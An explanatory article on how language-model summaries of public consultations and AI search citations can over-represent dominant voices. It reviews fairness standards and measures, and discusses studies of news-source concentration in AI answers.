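# How summaries written by language models favour dominant voices, and what this does to the range of views

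## What happens when a language model summarises many people

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers train it on very large quantities of text and then tune it for particular tasks, such as summarising. It can shorten a single report, or reduce ten thousand letters from the public to a few paragraphs on what the public thinks. Most people who read those paragraphs will never read the letters.

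Summarising many texts is harder than summarising one. As well as shortening them, the model has to identify what matters across all the sources, merge repeated points and handle contradictions between authors. Each of these steps can favour a dominant voice, which is a source or speaker with an advantage in numbers, fame, social standing, fluency or place in the input. When dominant voices take up more of the summary, its viewpoint diversity can fall, meaning that it contains fewer distinct views or divides its space among them less evenly.

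### Extractive and abstractive summaries

Older summarising programs were mostly extractive, meaning that they scored the sentences of the source and copied out the best ones. Language models normally produce abstractive summaries, which consist of newly written sentences. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) say in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* that recent models write abstractive summaries that read much more like human writing.

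Every sentence of an extractive summary has an author, so a reader can check whose views were included by counting the sentences from each person. In an abstractive summary, one sentence may blend forty people's complaints, or attribute a claim to a speaker who never made it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish inclusion bias, the systematic omission of some group's contributions, from hallucination bias, the systematic misreporting of them. They also point out that the standard automatic scores, which measure overlap in wording or meaning, can stay high even when a summary reports a speaker's opposition as support.

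Researchers often use embeddings to check abstractive summaries by machine. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Researchers usually measure this similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which equals 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as the texts have less in common. The measure is crude. For example, two letters about a new reservoir, one for and one against, may have very similar embeddings because they share a subject.

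### Where such summaries are in use

The most familiar case is the written answer that now appears above search results or in place of them. The system first retrieves a handful of documents, often by comparing the embedding of the question with the embeddings of stored passages, and a model then writes the answer from them. If retrieval misses a document, the model is not given its contents when it writes the answer.

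Governments have a different problem, since people send them the texts. Lazar and Manuali (2025) explain in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that an inclusive consultation produces a vast amount of text, which is extremely laborious to process. In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026), Beth Simone Noveck observes that AI now does in hours what once took teams days or weeks, and warns that each compression determines what an institution will come to know.

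Several governments already use language models to summarise public comments. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes systems at US federal agencies. The Justice Department's Docketscope detects duplicate and computer-generated comments, groups the rest by topic and picks out the substantive arguments, while the Energy Department's PermitAI extracts points from comments on environmental reviews. Canada used several language models to process about 64,600 responses about its national AI strategy, with human review at multiple stages. For parliamentary records, the evidence comes from experiments. Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise plenary debates of the European Parliament.

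### One consultation, stage by stage

In early 2025 the Independent Water Commission asked the public for evidence for its review of the water industry in England and Wales. It received 50,114 responses and used a government AI tool called Consult to help find the themes in the open-text answers (Independent Water Commission, 2025).

The first stage is deciding which responses to include and how to handle them. About 96% of the responses came through four campaigns organised by environmental and activist groups. Where a campaign's survey questions matched the official ones, the Commission merged the answers into the main analysis, and it noted that this greatly increased the volume on some questions. It reported the other campaign material separately, including 970 responses built on one template. Water companies, regulators and charities often sent long documents in their own format, which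 policy experts read individually. This was sensible because the documents did not fit the questionnaire and held a lot of extra material, but it meant that an expert read a company's submission while a private person's paragraph became part of a count. The number of responses and the standing of the institutions that sent them had therefore both influenced the analysis before any model ran.

The next stage divides the responses into batches. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, the government unit behind Consult, publishes the code of a package for this kind of analysis, *ThemeFinder*, and its *API reference* describes each step. (The Commission's run may have used an earlier version or other settings.) The package gives the model 50 responses at a time, in table order unless the analyst chooses another grouping, and the model proposes themes for each batch. If one respondent in a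 hundred holds a view, and the responses are well mixed, about 60% of the batches will not contain it. In most of the others, only one of the 50 responses will express it.

Order matters more when everything goes into the model as one long text. Models tend to neglect the middle of a long input, and Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. Splitting the text into small batches should reduce this problem, though the model may still neglect the middle of each batch.

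The model then merges similar themes, taking up to 75 at a time, and the program repeats this until no more than 30 remain or two passes in a row bring no reduction. The accompanying description states that there is no artificial target, but the code sets one of 30. A question with 25,000 answers makes 500 batches, and if each yielded ten themes, 5,000 themes would have to be reduced to about 30. A common theme appears in hundreds of batches, so it is very unlikely to be lost, but the model may merge a rare one into a broader theme in any round. For example, an objection to water meters in the homes of disabled people could end up under "affordability".

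After the merging, the model standardises the wording of the themes and assigns every response to one or more of them. If a person's point has been lost from the list, their response can at best be assigned to the nearest remaining theme. The package also flags responses that contain specific examples, data or detailed reasoning. Officials have good reason to want these, but the flag will tend to favour people with the time and training to write that way. An optional step aims at ten themes and, unless the analyst asks for all of them, returns only those that pass a "significance" threshold of 10%. Each theme has a count of the responses behind it, so this setting openly favours themes that more responses raise.

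The fourth stage is writing the summary. When the Commission asked which outcome mattered most, 361 people explained their choice of "other". The published summary lists the five most common themes in their explanations, from nationalisation (19% of responses) to regulation and accountability (9%), and leaves less common themes off the list. The percentages do show that about one in five of this group wanted nationalisation, which a sentence like "respondents called for nationalisation" would have hidden.

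Finally, people use the summary. This one informed the Commission's final report, and the UK government's October 2025 press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits the tool with helping to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator. If an official or a journalist now gives the published summary to another model, the input will contain the five themes but not the sixth. Unless somebody returns to the original responses, the second summary can only preserve or worsen any imbalance in the first.

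After the tool's first live use, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, the UK government promised that officials would always review the themes and the sorting. On the water responses, the sorting took about two hours and cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking it. The government reports that the tool agreed with one or both of two groups of human reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours the tool, because it had two chances to find a match. F1 scores are a fairer guide. They run from 0 to 1 and combine how many of the assigned labels are right with how many of the right labels were found. The tool scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, and the groups scored 0.74 against each other, so on average the tool did about as well as trained people. But a high average can hide poor results for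 a small group of respondents, and the published scores do not separate common views from rare ones.

### The kinds of dominance

The water consultation mixes several advantages that need separating, because they have different causes and probably different cures.

The plainest way for a view to dominate is for many people to hold it. A widely shared view should take up more of a summary than a rare one, so this is a problem only if it takes up more than its fair share. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports a test in which 1,000 Americans gave an opinion on a question and said whether they thought their view was a minority one. Every model tested represented the people who said they held a minority view less well than everyone else.

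A source's fame and institutional standing are separate from how many people agree with it. In the water review, human officials gave organisations their separate track. In a search answer, the model itself can create the advantage by favouring an item because of who published it, even when the content is the same. This is called source preference.

Kim and colleagues gave eight models the same public comments under different names and jobs. The summaries preserved less of the original meaning when a comment was attributed to a "street vendor" than when it was attributed to a "financial analyst". The substance of the argument also made a difference, but spelling and grammar mistakes added by the researchers made almost none. Correct English therefore seems to matter less than one might expect, at least in this setting.

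Unlike the other factors, a person's position in the input has no connection with what they say or who they are. A member of parliament who speaks in the middle of a debate is represented less well in the summary, whatever the speech contains.

In real collections these advantages tend to occur together. A trade association may be well known, write fluent prose and have members who send in similar letters. An audit of a finished summary can show that the association was well represented, but finding out which advantage was responsible requires an experiment that varies one thing at a time, as Kim and colleagues did with occupation.

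### Amplification and ordinary loss

A summary of a few sentences can't hold thousands of opinions, so a missing view doesn't prove that the model favoured other views. Suppose 100 people send letters, of which 70 support view A, 20 support view B and 10 support view C, and the summary has room for five points. Strict proportion would give A three and a half points, B one and C half a point. If five letters were drawn at random instead, C would be missing from about 58% of draws, and all five letters would support A in about 16%. A single summary that leaves out C, or even one that reports only A, may therefore reflect only the ordinary loss from shortening. If a model reported only A in summary after summary, chance would no longer explain it. This would be amplification, which means that a voice's share of the summary exceeds its share of the input by more than shortening alone would produce.

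Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, turns this idea into a test. The study measures coverage by how close each participant's text is, in embedding terms, to the nearest sentence of the official summary. It then compares this with the coverage obtained by replacing the six summary sentences with the texts of six randomly drawn participants, repeated 2,000 times. Two official summaries from Canada's consultation covered the participants less well than the average random draw. One weakness is that participants' texts may resemble one another in style as well as in content, which would help the random draws. Mahajan also grants that six random letters would not make a coherent policy document. Even so, the test is a much better way to separate ordinary loss from something worse than counting what is missing.

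A ministry choosing its method also needs to compare the model's summary with the one its own staff would have written. Lazar and Manuali think it plausible that civil servants' analysis also loses information and is biased, because people cannot reliably process so much text.

### Where the concern came from

Researchers began comparing each group's share of the input with its share of the summary before large language models came into wide use. According to *Fair Summarization* (2024), early work on summarising dealt with formal texts such as news articles, and fair representation became more of a concern as researchers turned to social media, where people from many backgrounds write in many styles. In *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content*, Dash, Shandilya and colleagues (2018) ran eight extractive programs on three sets of tweets and had each program select 50. On tweets about the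 2016 US election, 62% of the input favoured the Republican side, but the Republican share of the summaries ranged from 48% to 68% depending on the program. One program selected no neutral tweets, although these made up 7% of the input. The groups' tweets were of similar quality, so quality did not explain the gaps.

The tables in Dash and colleagues' study are more mixed than their conclusion that minority groups lost out in most cases. On tweets about #MeToo, women wrote 56% of the input, but six of the eight programs gave them a smaller share of the summary, so the smaller group gained. With only 50 tweets in a summary, a gap of about seven points could also be chance. It is safer to conclude only that the choice of program shifted the balance between groups, in directions nobody intended. Two years later, Keswani and Celis (2020), in *Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter*,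 found that common summarisers often under-represented certain dialects, which brought fluency, or at least conformity to standard English, into the discussion.

The worry extended to language models in 2023 through work on Polis, an online platform where people post short statements and vote anonymously on those of others. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023), Christopher Small and colleagues tried out Anthropic's model Claude on Polis discussions. They saw great promise in its summaries but warned of the risks, and found that the limit on how much text the model could take in at once markedly affected the quality of the results. Lazar and Manuali later argued that, in the extreme case, summarising is a decision procedure that turns many different inputs into a single output. Polis kept a tally of votes beside every statement, which a written summary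 can replace with a phrase like "many participants felt".

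## What a fair summary would be and how to measure it

Suppose a council proposes to close a shopping street to cars, and 100 people write in. Sixty are in favour, 25 are in favour only if disabled drivers keep their access, and 15 are opposed. A language model writes a five-sentence summary. Four sentences report the supporters' reasons, one reports the condition, and none mentions the opponents. Most people would feel that this summary is unfair, but there are at least four defensible views of what a fair one would look like, and they conflict.

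### Four standards

One answer is to give each view space in proportion to the number of people who hold it. The supporters would get 3 sentences, the conditional group 1.25 and the opponents 0.75, or 3, 1 and 1 in whole sentences. Someone who reads only the summary then gets a correct idea of how common each view is. But the shares depend on who took part, so a campaign that sends in another 50 letters gets more space. In a large consultation, a view held by 2% of people would get a tenth of a sentence, so in practice it would be left out.

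Another answer is to treat each view equally, which here means something like 2, 2 and 1. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach on contested political questions. It defines a neutral answer as one that opposing sides approve of as highly and as equally as possible. One of its arguments, taken from the philosopher John Rawls, is that people who did not know which side they would be on would choose a rule that treats the sides alike. It also notes that equality gives the smaller side more than its proportional share, and that smaller groups often have less power.

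They tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers with one short paragraph for each side earned average approval of 0.68 from the more conservative side and 0.69 from the more liberal side. Answers written wholly from a person's own side earned only slightly more, about 0.75. These were answers to political questions, not summaries of letters, but the results suggest that people will tolerate seeing the other side given equal space.

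Equal treatment also requires someone to decide what counts as a separate view. If an analyst merges the conditional group with the supporters, the opponents' fair share rises from a third of the summary to half, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

A weaker requirement is that a summary should at least mention every view. Researchers who test chatbots this way call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society regards as reasonable. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a 60-question test that sorts the people who answered each question into clusters by opinion. A response's score is the proportion of clusters it covers, so the street summary would score two out of three. A mention takes few words and prevents the worst outcome, since an official cannot follow up an objection that the summary leaves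 out.

However, Stray and colleagues point out that a score of this kind always improves when a response includes more views, while readers find longer responses harder to use. Some cutoff is therefore needed, and they suggest justified representation, a rule from voting theory. With 100 letters and five sentences, it would guarantee a place to any like-minded group of at least 20 people (100 divided by five), so the 15 opponents would not be guaranteed one. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the views a model covers should be ones that people actually hold or regard as defensible. Otherwise a model could raise its score by inventing views.

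The last standard gives weight to expertise or evidence and largely disregards how many people hold a view. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), in its tips for commenters, says that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. If one opponent of the street closure encloses traffic counts showing that cars would divert past a school, that letter deserves a sentence in the summary even if the other 99 people disagree. This standard makes sense when officials are looking for facts they have missed, but it requires whoever writes the summary to judge the quality of evidence. The EPA's tips also advise commenters to mention relevant professional experience, so a person's occupation can count as well as their argument.

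### The false-balance objection

The usual objection to giving views equal space is that it creates false balance, presenting them as evenly matched when they are not. The mismatch can be in how many people hold each view or in how much evidence supports it.

On numbers, *WARP* (2026), which proposes a way to make AI answers reflect the spread of opinion in a community, includes a blunt instruction for the model that judges the answers. It calls equal weight for a 10% minority and a 70% majority misleading, even if well-intentioned. On evidence, the worry is that space lends credibility. Suppose the opponents write that the closure will delay ambulances, and no study supports them. A summary that gives them as much room as everyone else may persuade readers that the risk is real. Some of the participants in the experiment by Stray and colleagues complained of this kind of thing. One wrote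 of school vouchers that there were no two sides to consider. (Such complaints were rare: only 4% of ratings of the balanced answers were very low.)

A consultation, however, records opinion and does not settle facts. "Some residents fear that ambulances will be slower" is true of the letters whether or not ambulances will be slower. If the summary omits it, the council loses the chance to answer the fear. Stray and colleagues similarly limit their definition to questions of value, such as whether to favour carbon taxes, and do not apply it to whether the climate is changing. They also argue that an idea with enough believers to cause a recognisable controversy is no longer fringe, and that factions shut out of democratic processes are likely to attack democracy.

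This is a good reply to the complaint about evidence, as long as the summary attributes each claim to the people who made it. Without attribution, "The closure may slow ambulances" presents a fear as a finding. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about numbers, because a summary meant to record opinion fails if it makes 15 people look like 60. For consultations, the best combination is probably proportional space, a guaranteed mention for any view with more than a stated level of support, and a count beside each view. In a search answer about a medical treatment, evidence should matter much more than how many people hold a view, because the reader wants to know what is true.

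### Putting numbers on the example

Total variation distance measures how far a summary departs from proportion. To compute it, take the difference between each view's share of the letters and its share of the summary, ignore the signs, add the differences up and halve the total:

(|0.60 − 0.80| + |0.25 − 0.20| + |0.15 − 0|) / 2 = 0.20

This means a fifth of the summary would have to go to other views to match the letters. A perfect match would score 0, but that is impossible with five whole sentences. The best possible split, 3/1/1, scores 0.05.

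The gap says nothing about how varied the summary is. For that, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, borrow a measure that ecologists use for species, and apply it to the claims that language models make. It is called Hill-Shannon diversity, and its formula is

exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

where *p* is each view's share and the sum runs over all the views. For the letters, the sum comes to 0.938 and the result is about 2.55. For the summary, the sum is 0.500 and the result about 1.65. These are effective numbers of views. The letters are as diverse as 2.55 equally common views would be, and the summary is as diverse as 1.65.

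A plain count of views is simpler, but it treats a split of 98, 1 and 1 as being as diverse as an even three-way split, whereas the effective number for the uneven split is only 1.12. Entropy, the sum inside the formula, accounts for the shares, but its logarithmic scale makes comparisons awkward. By contrast, twice the effective number means twice the diversity. The effective number still depends on sample size, because larger samples from a varied source include more rare views. Wright and colleagues therefore trim their samples until they are about equally complete before comparing them.

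| Sentences (for / conditional / against) | Proportional gap | Effective number of views | Views mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 1 / 0 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 3 / 1 / 1 | 0.05 | 2.59 | 3 |
| 2 / 2 / 1 | 0.20 | 2.87 | 3 |

The model's summary and the nearly equal 2/2/1 summary have the same proportional gap, although the first underrepresents the smaller groups and the second underrepresents the largest. The effective number differs between them, but it does not depend on which view gets which share. A summary that gave the opponents four sentences and left out all 60 supporters would also score 1.65. A higher number does not always mean a more faithful summary either, since the 2/2/1 summary is more diverse than the letters themselves. Reporting both figures is safer, but neither can distinguish amplification from ordinary loss in a single summary, because five letters drawn at random would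 miss the opponents about 44% of the time.

### Proportional representation and why coverage replaced it

These calculations require knowing which view each sentence belongs to, which is hard to determine in an abstractive summary. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, set out the first systematic definitions of fairness for such summaries. They call the proportional standard "ratio fairness" (later papers call it proportional representation) and the equal one "equal fairness", and let users set any other target. They ran their experiments on ratio fairness but say it is not more important than the alternatives.

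Their method first calculates each group's share of the words in the source. It then estimates each group's share of the summary, either by checking whose texts contain each word or by using a trained model to score how well each group's texts match the summary. A summary fails if any group's share of it is less than 80% of that group's share of the source. In the street example, the summary fails because the opponents' share is too low. The conditional group's share just meets the threshold, since 0.20 is exactly 80% of 0.25.

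About 75% of GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews failed this test. Human-written summaries of Amazon reviews did no better. When Zhang and colleagues matched texts by shared words, 95% of the human-written summaries failed, compared with 68% of those by GPT-3.5. A different matching method gave similar failure rates for the two, at 92% and 93%. Each summary covered only eight reviews with up to five different star ratings, so the 80% rule was hard for anyone to satisfy, and some of these failures must result from the ordinary loss of detail in shortening.

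The method has two oddities. First, it counts words rather than people. If each opponent of the street closure wrote three times as much as each other participant, the opponents' share of the source would rise from 15% to about 35%. Second, Zhang and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold from 80% to zero for cases where a bare mention is enough. Every summary would then pass, even one that leaves a group out, because no share can be less than zero. A small positive threshold would do what they intend.

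Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, raised two deeper objections. The first is that people repeat one another, so if nearly all 60 supporters want a quieter street, a proportional summary has to make that point three times or pad it out. The second is that a language model can write "most respondents want a quieter street, and a few worry about deliveries", which gives the two sides similar amounts of space while making clear which is larger. A measure based on amounts of text would count that sentence as unfair to the majority.

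Under their replacement, Equal Coverage, each document should have the same chance of being reflected in the summary, whichever group it comes from. GPT-3.5 first splits the summary into simple sentences that each state one fact. An entailment model, which is trained to judge whether one text implies another, then estimates the probability that each document implies each sentence. The method averages these probabilities within each group and compares each group's average with the average for all documents. The score is the mean difference, so 0 is perfectly fair.

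This is a better measurement, but it also changes the standard of fairness. The space a group should get now depends much more on the variety of what its members say than on how many members it has. Suppose everyone within each group of letter-writers says the same thing. One sentence then covers a whole group, and the score is 0 only if every group gets the same number of sentences. Now suppose the 60 supporters divide evenly among three reasons. A sentence on one reason covers only 20 of them, so they need three sentences to reach the coverage that the opponents get from one, and a 3/1/1 split becomes perfectly fair.

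Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with the older measure, proportional representation, on 25 summaries where the two disagreed. Human raters sided with Equal Coverage in 17 cases and with proportional representation in 8. This is encouraging but not decisive. Raters choosing at random would favour Equal Coverage at least as often about 5% of the time, and these raters first had to identify all the unique opinions in the reviews, which may have led them to think about the points made rather than the people making them. Equal Coverage may also work poorly on claims about what "most respondents" want, the wording that inspired it, because no single letter strictly implies such a claim.

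Li and colleagues also proposed Coverage Parity, which measures whether a model consistently favours one group across many summaries. A model that favours supporters in half its summaries and opponents in the other half is unfair in each summary but has no overall bias. Averaging the scores of single summaries cannot distinguish this model from one that always favours supporters. When summarising Amazon reviews, most models favoured the negative ones overall.

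The definitions that preceded coverage are still in use. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political bias in news summaries, uses both ratio fairness and equal fairness.

### Coverage by similarity

Both methods need documents already sorted into groups, which few consultations provide. Mahajan's embedding-based coverage scores need only the participants' texts and the summary. A participant counts as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation (a measure of spread) below the average.

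That line moves with the scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 16% of people fall below it however good or bad the summary is, so the total number excluded is not very informative. Which kinds of people fall below the line is more useful to know. The result also depends on what the summaries are compared with. Another, apparently later, abstract of Mahajan's paper compares the official Canadian summaries with random text of the same length instead of with whole submissions, and the summaries now do better on average, not worse. Whether that difference is statistically significant depends on the embedding model.

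A more basic problem is that similarity can miss a reversed position, as with the two reservoir letters. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with two almost identical sentences about research grants. Their similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated.

The same problem occurs in search. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) told embedding models to find arguments for or against a claim. With the best standard model, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Further training cut this to 2% on held-out examples from the same collection, but on another set of examples it raised the proportion of results with the right stance but the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%. Coverage scores for summaries rely on the same kind of comparison, so an opponent of the street closure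 could get a high score from the sentence "residents welcomed the closure of the street to cars".

Entailment models should work better here, because they are trained to distinguish agreement from contradiction. But Li and colleagues could not find suitable data to check the models' accuracy on reviews or tweets.

### Asking people, and asking models instead

The most direct method is to ask people whether a summary represents them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 Americans each wrote an opinion on a question, then rated a summary of other people's opinions from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how well it captured their own view. A person can notice a reversed position or a missing condition that a similarity score would not detect.

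These ratings also have problems. None of the raters had written the opinions that the models summarised, so a low score might mean only that nobody in the original group shared the rater's view. Raters may also mark a summary down because they dislike it. When Stray and colleagues asked separately about approval, fairness, bias and whether an answer included the person's own view, the replies were so strongly correlated that the questions seemed to measure a single attitude.

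Human ratings are also slow and expensive, so researchers often ask a language model to predict them. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, no general-purpose model's scores had a correlation above 0.4 with people's scores. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect match in ranking or a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means neither kind of relationship.) At 0.4, a model's scores account for only about 16% of the variation in people's scores. For representativeness, the better models' correlations were about 0.30 to 0.35. A small model trained on the human ratings did better, averaging about 0.48 across the four qualities that people rated. The study's finding that models represent minority opinions less well relies on this trained model's scores.

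Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human ratings. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion with a summary, so we can't tell how closely two people would have agreed, and even an ideal judge would not have reached a correlation of 1. Averages are more trustworthy than individual scores because much of the noise cancels out. The trained judge's ranking of five summarising models by average representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, although five models is a very small number.

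Several judge models can agree with each other and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) found that two small judge models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings but 0.53 with each other. Both also tended to give higher scores than people did. The task was not opinion summaries and the models were not the strongest available, but judges that share a mistake will agree about it in any task. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends checking automated judges against people, particularly on perspectives that the judge model is unfamiliar with. For the street closure, people would check the judge's scores for the 15 opponents separately, because the other 85 letters could produce a good average on their own.

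## Which publications AI systems choose and cite

The measures in the last section compare a summary with its source texts. When somebody asks a chatbot about an election, the system first has to find and choose the texts it will summarise.

### From question to citation

In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) tracked how AI systems chose and cited publications before the US midterm elections. Every day for 18 days, they asked five AI models the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races and recorded more than 15,750 answers.

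A model's training ends well before polling day, so it has to search the web for anything recent. It writes search queries, reads some of the pages they return and cites a few. The queries therefore affect which pages it can cite, and they differed between models. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers but for the candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini searched mainly for positions and hardly ever for polls.

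The citations differed just as much. About a quarter of GPT's went to government websites and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude almost never cited either, and more than half of its citations went to news. Each model also cited a different news outlet most often: the Associated Press (AP) for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls. When two models answered the same question on the same day, they usually shared less than 10% of their sources.

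This is reassuring for anyone who fears that all AI systems will send readers to the same few newspapers. It is less reassuring for people who use only one system, and one question about one kind of election is not enough to establish how far the pattern extends.

A publisher's name can affect its chances of being cited in two ways. The search engine may rank well-known sites higher, and the name or web address normally appears next to the text when the model chooses among the results. Citation counts alone can't separate these two effects.

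### How concentrated the citations are

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which competition regulators use to assess mergers, measures how far a few firms dominate a market. For news outlets, it is the sum of the squares of their percentage shares. If three newspapers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a country's readers, the HHI is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If an AI system gives the same papers 70%, 20% and 10% of its citations, the HHI of the citations is 5,400, or 1.42 times as high. The maximum is 10,000, when one outlet has all the readers or citations. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives an effective number of outlets, here 2.6 for readers and 1.9 for citations. This works like the effective number of views in the last section, except that squaring gives the largest shares more influence.

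*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) identified the owners of 9,761 news outlets, estimated concentration in 77 countries and compared web traffic with citations by AI systems. The main data cover five systems. Citations were more concentrated than traffic in 67% to 86% of countries, depending on the system. The table gives the median ratio of the two concentration indices, with outlets counted separately and then grouped by owner.

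| System | Citations ÷ traffic, by outlet | Citations ÷ traffic, by owner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.08 | 1.79 |
| Copilot | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

A smaller dataset, which adds Perplexity and another OpenAI model, points the same way but with wide margins of error.

The extra citations do not simply go to the outlets with the largest audiences. The most-cited outlet was the most-visited one in only 21 of 76 countries. Copilot cited public broadcasters, many of which have huge audiences, at about a fifth of the rate that their traffic would predict. The systems' rankings of outlets also correlated more closely with one another (a median of 0.65) than with traffic (0.51), so something other than audience size seems to be leading them to similar choices.

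Some of the concentration is probably ordinary loss, because an answer has room for only a few links. Suppose a system picked outlets at random, in proportion to their traffic, in a market with an HHI of 1,000. The average HHI of its citations would be 1,180 in a sample of fifty and about 1,009 in a sample of a thousand. Chance could therefore explain a ratio like Grok's in a country with few recorded citations, but not in a country with many. The main data also come from English questions weighted towards the United States, so they are poor evidence of what a reader in Brazil sees. Carragher acknowledges both problems and treats the results on AI as hypotheses for longer studies to test.

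Carragher also estimates that concentration of ownership would rise by 33% if all US search traffic to news passed through Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and readers followed the citations. The comparable figure for Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery is about 10%. The scenario is best read as a thought experiment, because people click on only about one AI citation in twenty, by an estimate that Carragher cites.

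An earlier audit, *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025), analysed 12 models' answers to questions from real users, collected between March and May 2025 on a website where people compare AI search tools. Of the 366,087 citations, 9% went to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to 20 outlets, including 22.8% to Reuters and 12.2% to AP. The top 20 received 31.9% of Google's news citations and 28.5% of Perplexity's. The published shares imply that OpenAI's news citations were as concentrated as if they had been split equally among roughly 12 outlets. The equivalent number is at least 80 for Google and at least 80 for Perplexity.

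Yang's own measure is the Gini index, which runs from 0, when every outlet gets the same number of citations, to 1, when one outlet gets them all. It was 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google. Perplexity scored higher than Google, even though its top 20 outlets had a smaller share of citations, because it cited more outlets (1,430 against 881), many of them only once or twice. These rarely cited outlets raise the index but give readers more variety, so the effective number is a better measure of the range of sources.

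### Concentrated compared with what?

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) compared AI answers with the search results that people would otherwise have read, which neither audit does. They submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google in March and April 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of them, and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The five most-cited websites received 20% of the citations in these summaries, whereas the top five received 47% of the links on the first page of results. Of the domains cited in the summaries, 29.8% did not appear on the first page.

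Citations in AI Overviews are more concentrated than traffic in Carragher's study, but less concentrated than ordinary search results in Xu and colleagues' study. The two findings are compatible because Carragher counts only news outlets and compares citations with visits, many of which don't start from a search. Xu and colleagues count every kind of website and compare citations with the links on Google's first page. Of those links, 49.9% led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with 14.2% of the AI citations.

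Counting citations by website does not show how many different speakers are cited, which matters for the range of views. YouTube counts as one source, but a hundred YouTube links may lead to a hundred different people, while a hundred Reuters links lead to one news organisation. By citing such platforms less, Google's summaries spread their citations over more websites but may reach fewer independent speakers. None of these studies counted speakers, so they do not show whether this happens.

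### What citation counts leave out

The variety of outlets an answer cites can differ from the variety of views it contains. A single Reuters report can quote a senator from each party and a trade union, so an answer that cites only that report may still include several views. Ten local papers can print the same agency story, so an answer that cites all ten may include only one. Yahoo, the outlet Claude cites most often, republishes a great deal of other outlets' work.

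Yang found that left-leaning outlets received between 14.5% and 26.3% of news citations, depending on the provider, and right-leaning outlets between 0.3% and 1.2%. The rest went to outlets in the centre. Yang classified outlets by which party's registered voters shared their links on Twitter, so the labels describe an outlet's audience, not the article that the model cited. The gap might come from the model, the search engine or what is available on the web, and Yang's data can't separate these. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a similar pattern when chatbots checked political claims. Nearly 99% of the cited sources were generally credible, but the mix leaned left, and the cause remained unclear.

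AI systems also cite state-controlled media more often when people ask in a country's own language. Carragher found that these media received 16.7% of the citations to that country's outlets, compared with 6.0% when people asked in English. Russia and China account for most of the difference. State outlets received about the share of citations that their traffic would predict, while commercial outlets of similar size received only 61% of the predicted share. The search step may explain much of the effect of language, since a Russian query will tend to find pages in Russian.

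A citation also doesn't show how the model used the page. Xu and colleagues broke the AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11% of them. The true figure could be as low as about 5%, because the researchers did not collect social media pages that might have supported some of these claims. A model can also cite a source without adopting its claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, but the chatbots repeated false stories or left them unchallenged less often than the search engines did.

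### Separating the name from the content

Reuters may get so many citations because it is famous, or because it publishes a lot of clear, free, factual copy. To find out whether the name itself matters, researchers have to keep the text the same and change only the publication it is attributed to.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models pairs of news stories with the same meaning, labelled each story with a different outlet's name and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. If only the text mattered, each outlet would be chosen about half the time. Several models, mainly the larger ones, consistently favoured some outlets, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed on the ranking. The effect depended on the label being recognisable. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under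 its ordinary name, but only 53% of the time under its X handle.

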